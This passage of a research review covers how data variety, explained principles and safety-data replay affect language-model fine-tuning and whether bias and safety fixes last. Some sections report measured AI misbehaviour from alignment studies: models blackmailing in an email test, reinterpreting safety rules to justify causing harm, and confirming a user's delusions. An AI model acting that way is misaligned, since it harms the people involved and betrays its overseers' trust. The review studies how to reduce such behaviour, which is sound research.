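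| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits in everyday texts | Ordinary chat data, with or without examples of the traits | Improvement on most tests |

Differences in later training probably explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations that demonstrated the same principles, and found that the documents did little without them. OpenAI left out the conversations, so its negative result is compatible with the full method working, but it is evidence that documents can't completely replace demonstrations.

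The documents also differed in content: Li and colleagues' set out principles for the model, while many of OpenAI's told stories about invented characters, such as a data-center monitor named Astra. The stories gave reasons for the characters' choices, so a lack of reasons can't explain the weak result. But a model may not connect those reasons with its own behavior. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that documents promoting animal welfare worked better when they presented concern for animals as typical of AI assistants.

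OpenAI's tests also covered many subjects and included realistic conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, whereas the email test matched the subject of Li and colleagues' specification. Among OpenAI's chat tests, the stories about good AIs helped only on blackmail, the test most like the email test.

The amount of text explains little, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues. Model size may matter, but success did not steadily increase with size in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The study used documents to confine bad behavior to a special context, which worked with a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably with 30-billion and 550-billion versions.

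### Reasons, documents and variety

The case for this method combines three claims: that giving reasons helps, that documents teach better than conversations, and that the documents should be varied. The evidence is strongest for the first claim. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the values behind them, and one instead added more detailed subrules of the same total length. They trained on the same amount of data for each specification.

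Subrules and explanations both reduced misbehavior in the email test. Explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Subrules spell out more cases, which is a written form of wider coverage, so both reasons and wider coverage helped.

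A model can also learn reasons from chat data. In the experiments behind *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic also got good results far from the training data with chat advice that explained its ethical reasoning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the two formats by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents or a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, all favorable to animals. The document-trained model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the other scored 40%. But the documents provided 5.12 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of format. The documents' advantage shrank to 6 points after further training on 2,500 unrelated chat examples and had disappeared after 5,000.

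Some of the benefit of documents may come from the demonstrations they contain. About half of the trading documents worked through a specific case. With these included, the documents raised Charter-following in Gemma 3 12B from 22% to 65% after ambiguous fine-tuning. When Baines and colleagues replaced that half with general descriptions, the rate rose only to 37%.

The case for varied documents is based mostly on researchers' experience. Baines and colleagues planned their trading documents around 68 formats and 36 kinds of situation, and the effect was still fragile. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated key phrases across different subjects, and their documents resembled one another more than the question-and-answer pairs did. Google DeepMind's documents had a recurring plot in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that it was right. Google DeepMind removed this plot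 but didn't measure the effect. It did measure the effect of filtering its chat data to remove answers that opened with emotional validation. The retrained model opened this way less often (20% of answers, down from 26%), but it confirmed a client's delusions about as often as before.

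## How much variety is enough, of what kind, and whether the fix lasts

Adding new wordings to a training set usually means adding more examples too, so either could explain an improvement. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers hold the number of examples fixed and spread them over more rules, wordings, facts or starting problems. In the earlier toy model, training on K frames left a gap of 1/(K + 1) in an unseen frame, so the first few frames closed most of the gap. Some experiments on real models show the same pattern. In others, performance doesn't improve until variety reaches a threshold, or it gets worse when there is too much variety.

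### A threshold in the number of rules

The sharpest threshold comes from a task without natural language. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models from scratch to apply a replacement rule to a string of letters, so the rule "an → o" turns "banana" into "boana". Every training set had a million examples, but the number of rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, despite seeing thousands of examples of each training rule. With 1,000 or more rules, the models always learned to do so, even from only a handful of examples per rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

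The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. The researchers restricted the training rules to strings with a special structure, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated patterns (abcabc) or mirrored patterns. Models trained on one kind could apply new rules of that kind but scored zero on less restricted ones. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns didn't help, but combining all three kinds did.

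In another test, the string to be replaced appeared between 1 and 20 times in the input. The table shows accuracy for different training sets.

| Times the string appeared in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

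Using 1,000 rules with varied inputs worked better than using 2,000 rules with any fixed number of appearances. With only 200 rules, varied inputs made no difference. A model may therefore need several kinds of variety at once, much as BERT needed varied sentence structures for one rule and varied numbers for another.

The threshold of 400 is specific to this task and to models that started with no knowledge of language. More varied instructions also helped when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a harder task, replacing a word and then encrypting it. But the task was still to follow instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning to ignore a detail.

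### More templates for the same examples

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*, studied a situation closer to a developer's. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, which reads images, on the same 665,000 examples each time, varying the number of instruction templates from 10 to 15,000. They tested the models on five sets of questions about images, using 25 handwritten templates that their template generator could not have produced.

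Average accuracy rose with the number of templates and then fell. It peaked at 5,000 templates for the 7-billion-parameter model and at 100 for the 13-billion one. The exact peaks are uncertain because they differed between question sets and each set had only 100 questions. A program made all 15,000 templates by putting synonyms into 24 sentence patterns, so the later additions were probably mostly new combinations of words and patterns already in use. That could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but not why it fell.

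The earlier *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) compared 1, 4 and 10 templates per data set and found almost no benefit from the extra wordings. The small difference disappeared once the training included enough data sets for each type of task, so it seems that varying the tasks made it largely unnecessary to vary the wording.

Accuracy can also level off before consistency does. *A Multi-Modal AI Copilot for Single-Cell Analysis with Instruction Following* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about gene activity, using 0.5%, 5%, 50% or 100% of the available templates. On unseen templates, accuracy was about the same with 50% as with 100%, but results varied less across templates with 100%. This variation matters more than average accuracy for a taught invariance, so a developer who stops adding templates when accuracy levels off may stop too early.

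Sadrieh also found that gains shrank as templates were added, but tested a much lower range, from one template per data set to an average of about six. Picking a single good template is hard, because the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of the data sets. Shuffling all the reworded copies together gave the highest accuracy in three of four models, while processing every wording of an example in the same training step tended to give the lowest accuracy of the multi-template arrangements. Each new template also added a copy of every example, so the number of distinct training texts grew with the number of templates.

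Varied wording can't replace practice in a difficult skill. *FERMAT* (2023) added 100,000 arithmetic problems to a training set of 200,000, generated either from the same templates or from more varied ones. It concluded that template variety is important, but accuracy was still lower on large numbers and some decimals.

### Several wordings for each fact

A data set can contain many wordings overall and still state each fact in only one way. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated six-sentence biographies of them, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it to answer questions about half the people, and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly.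 With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

Each type of sentence in the single biographies came from about 50 templates, so the phrasing was varied. But each person's employer appeared in only one sentence, always after the same four sentences about that person. The researchers could rarely identify the employer from the model's internal state until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text instead of to the person's name. It did best on birth dates (33%), which came right after the person's name.

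By the same reasoning, a set of word swaps with a thousand names and 50 frames may be too narrow if each name appears in only one frame. A developer should spread each name over several frames.

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on 100 artificial facts and ten templates. They varied the share of templates each fact appeared in from 10% to 90%, then tested each fact in the remaining templates. With some kinds of template, models trained at the lowest variety never recovered, however long they were trained. High variety slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end, while intermediate variety was best when training was short. A short experiment can therefore make variety look harmful. Short training might explain part of the decline in the image models, although Wang and colleagues did not test longer training.

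*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) appears to disagree, because it found that the benefit of variety nearly disappeared in larger models. It inserted facts into pretraining text, using either one template 100 times or several templates, and measured how well the models retained the facts. The model trained on single biographies also retained its facts, but it couldn't use them to answer questions.

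### Measuring variety

One of the simplest measures of variety divides the number of different pairs of neighboring words in a data set by the total number of pairs. The frame "The manager spoke to [NAME] yesterday" has five pairs, two of which include the name. Filled with ten different names, it produces 50 pairs, of which 3 + 2 × 10 = 23 are different, so the score is 0.46. With a thousand names, the score is 2,003/5,000, or 0.40. The score hardly falls, even though a thousand sentences now share one frame, because each new name adds two new pairs. If the developer first replaces all the names with the same placeholder, the scores are 0.1 and 0.001, which reflect the repetition much better.

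Another measure converts each text into a vector and averages the distance between pairs of texts:

spread = average of 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the vectors of two texts. These vectors mainly represent meaning, so the measure can miss differences in wording. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared answers by people and by language models to a collection of 15,000 requests. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording between answers, the people's answers scored 89 and the models' answers 80. Their spreads in meaning were much closer, at 0.97 and 0.95. As the amount of text grew, the people's vocabulary also grew much faster than the models' did.

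A newer approach separates two ways in which generated data can be poor. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a generated data set with a reference set that has the desired range. Let c be the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text. Let W be the average distance that the generated texts would have to move to match the whole reference set in the right proportions, and κ the average distance between two reference texts. Then

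fidelity = exp(−c/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − c)/κ).

Suppose the reference set has four equally common kinds of sentence, each at distance 1 from the others. Two sentences picked at random differ in kind three quarters of the time, so κ is 0.75. If every generated sentence is of the first kind, c is 0 and fidelity is 1. But three quarters of the generated sentences would have to change kind to match the reference set, so W is 0.75 and diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. Diversity rises to 0.51 with two kinds in equal numbers, 0.72 with three and 1 with all four.

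The researchers tested these measures on variants of GSM8K, which has about 7,400 school mathematics problems for training. They made seven data sets of about the same size, each by choosing between 0.1% and 10% of the problems as seeds and having GPT-4.1 write variants of them. The smallest selection had about seven seeds with 999 variants each, and the largest about 740 seeds with nine each. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on each data set and tested them on new problems.

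Accuracy rose with the number of seeds for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the larger model did well with fewer seeds. In the smaller model, the correlation between diversity and accuracy was 0.97, while fidelity had no significant relationship with accuracy. Problems generated from the full set of seeds gave better results than the original problems, so the use of model-written problems doesn't alone explain why the narrow sets did worse.

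The correlation comes from only seven data sets made in the same way, so any measure that increased with the number of seeds might have predicted accuracy well. The score also depends on the reference set. If that set contains only chat questions, training data without any tool use can still get a perfect score.

### Why generated variants repeat

A thousand variants generated by a model from the same prompt are a thousand samples from the same probability distribution, which may favor a few patterns. Suppose five patterns each have a probability of 18%, and the remaining 10% is divided equally among a thousand others. A thousand samples would contain about 100 different patterns, but about 900 of the samples would use the five most likely ones.

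Schaffelder and Gatt's results suggest that chat models have narrow output distributions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers by other small models and 7.0 on answers by people. Larger models' answers overlapped in wording about as much as smaller models' did. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may restrict the structure of their answers, regardless of model size.

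More examples can still help when the data is somewhat repetitive. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) generated all its data with one model and one set of prompts, and performance still improved steadily each time the number of examples doubled. Rewording the instructions also improved performance on one of its tests when the number of examples was fixed.

The more reliable remedy is to change what the generator starts from. The GSM8K experiment did this with different seed problems. *FineInstructions* (2026) did it on a much larger scale by matching 4.3 million instruction templates to documents from pretraining data. This produced about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. Even this method had diminishing returns. The number of templates in use grew as approximately 16,891 × x^0.24, where x is the number of documents, so doubling the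 documents added only about 18% more templates.

A program can also combine sentence parts at random, as Wang, Song and colleagues did for their image model. Their program was equally likely to pick any template, which avoids a language model's biases but limits the variety to the patterns that people wrote.

Using several generating models may help too. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on the same number of questions, answered either by Llama alone or by four different models. The four-model data made the fine-tuned models better at predicting text written by people and usually made their answers less predictable. But the study tested only one source and four sources, so it can't show where the benefit levels off. The single source was also always a Llama model, so the improvement may have come from using other companies' models rather than several models.

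### The costs of variety

Generating more varied data produces more mistakes. Some of the new mathematics problems had negative or fractional answers, although all the original answers were positive whole numbers, so the researchers had another model change the numbers. Mistakes are harder to find in data meant to teach an invariance, because a simple format check can't detect when a rewrite has made the original label wrong.

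When the number of examples is fixed, adding variety also leaves fewer examples of the main task. *Only-IF*, a follow-up by Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on 20,000 examples, replacing some of the coding exercises with general instructions.

| General instructions among the 20,000 examples | Average score on coding tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 |
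| 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 |

Replacing a tenth of the data helped more than training on 75,000 coding exercises, which gave a score of 66.4. Replacing more than a tenth reduced the benefit.

Training models to resist bias with varied wording need not damage their other abilities. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) fine-tuned three models on reworded versions of biased prompts. The models became more resistant to bias, and their accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most about 1%, which was not statistically significant.

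### Debiased models after further fine-tuning

A fix must also survive later training. Anthropic's improvements to Claude lasted through reinforcement learning that also discouraged harm, but most of the effects of OpenAI's documents disappeared during reasoning training. Research on social bias has tested whether corrections survive fine-tuning for a particular task.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) set out a basic design for testing whether a fix lasts. The steps are to fine-tune a model to reduce bias on one or more data sets, replace its final layer, and then fine-tune it on a new task without bias correction. According to *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), the first fine-tuning step helped to reduce bias in later tasks.

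Steed and colleagues' own results were less encouraging. They reduced bias in RoBERTa, a small language model, by correcting its word representations, and then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The resulting classifier was about as biased as without the correction. It was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography used "he" rather than "she".

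The fine-tuning data explained most of the remaining bias. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's training biographies corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the model's accuracy for women relative to men, while a large change in the pretrained model's bias corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. But balancing the number of men and women in the biographies barely helped, perhaps because the wording of the biographies still differed by gender.

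Newer models may retain corrections better. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. The training penalized any difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then used the models in systems that predicted credit risk, employment and income, some of which involved further fine-tuning. The predictions were fairer in most settings, and adding counterfactual data augmentation for the later task improved them further. This conflicts with the results for RoBERTa, but the models, correction methods and tasks all differed.

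The order of training can matter too. *GRADIEND* applied its correction before or after fine-tuning on a test of pronoun understanding. GPT-2 lost the benefit when it was fine-tuned after the correction. In most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced measured bias, and the correction added little.

That last result shows why these studies need a control. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that earlier work often compared a model fine-tuned on debiased data with the original pretrained model. Any improvement could have come from fine-tuning in general, so the study also fine-tuned models on the biased version of the data as a control.

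Another approach is to correct bias during the later fine-tuning. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) note in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning can amplify social biases because it optimizes average performance. Their method, which considers several demographic groups, reduced bias in BERT models with little loss of performance. But it works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it.

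### Replaying safety data

A developer can also mix some of the earlier training data into the later training, which researchers call replay. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model generate a substitute by writing safety-related requests and answering them. The researchers removed near-duplicates and irrelevant requests, and used a separate safety model to find unsafe answers. They revised these answers, which gave better results than deleting them.

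They then fine-tuned four models on five ordinary tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the training examples. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on safety tests after this fine-tuning. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety data sets.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
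| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

The self-generated data reduced harmful answers in every model. For OLMo 2, it worked about as well as the original safety data, which gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.60%. BeaverTails made three of the models much worse, so safety data from another source can make a model worse.

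Some of the improvement probably came from new safety training rather than from preserving the model's original safety. Before fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the prompts in one test. After fine-tuning, the rate was 22.9% without replay and below 1% with replay, so replay left the model safer than it was originally. The revised answers had corrected some of its original mistakes.

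Replay usually changed accuracy on the ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronoun understanding and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

### Would more variety make a fix last longer?

The toy model suggests that variety helps a fix last mainly when the developer also uses replay. Suppose a developer corrects K frames, and later training on M new frames restores the full gap of 1 in those frames. Without replay, the gap in an unseen frame becomes

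1 − K/((K + 1)(M + 1)).

If M is nine, the gap is 0.95 after correcting one frame and 0.91 after correcting nine, so the extra variety hardly helps. If the later training also includes the corrected frames, the earlier formula for mixing corrected and ordinary frames applies, and the gap is 0.91 with one corrected frame and 0.53 with nine.

Fang and colleagues' theory also supports broad coverage. Their upper limit on the loss of safety increases the more the replayed requests differ from those in the original safety training, and a narrow set would differ more. But they compared different sources of safety data, not narrow and varied versions of the same source.

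The other studies don't answer the question either. Steed and colleagues varied the strength of their correction, not the variety of examples behind it. The 2020 design allows bias correction on several data sets, but this changes the tasks as well as the wording. Schaffelder and Gatt found that the number and size of the generating models affected how well fine-tuned models resisted harmful requests, but they varied the later training data, not the original safety training.

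A simple, direct test could show whether a more varied correction lasts better. A developer could teach the same invariance with 3 frames and with 300, using the same number of examples, and then fine-tune both models on an ordinary task, with and without replay. The developer would measure the counterfactual gap in new frames before and after the fine-tuning.
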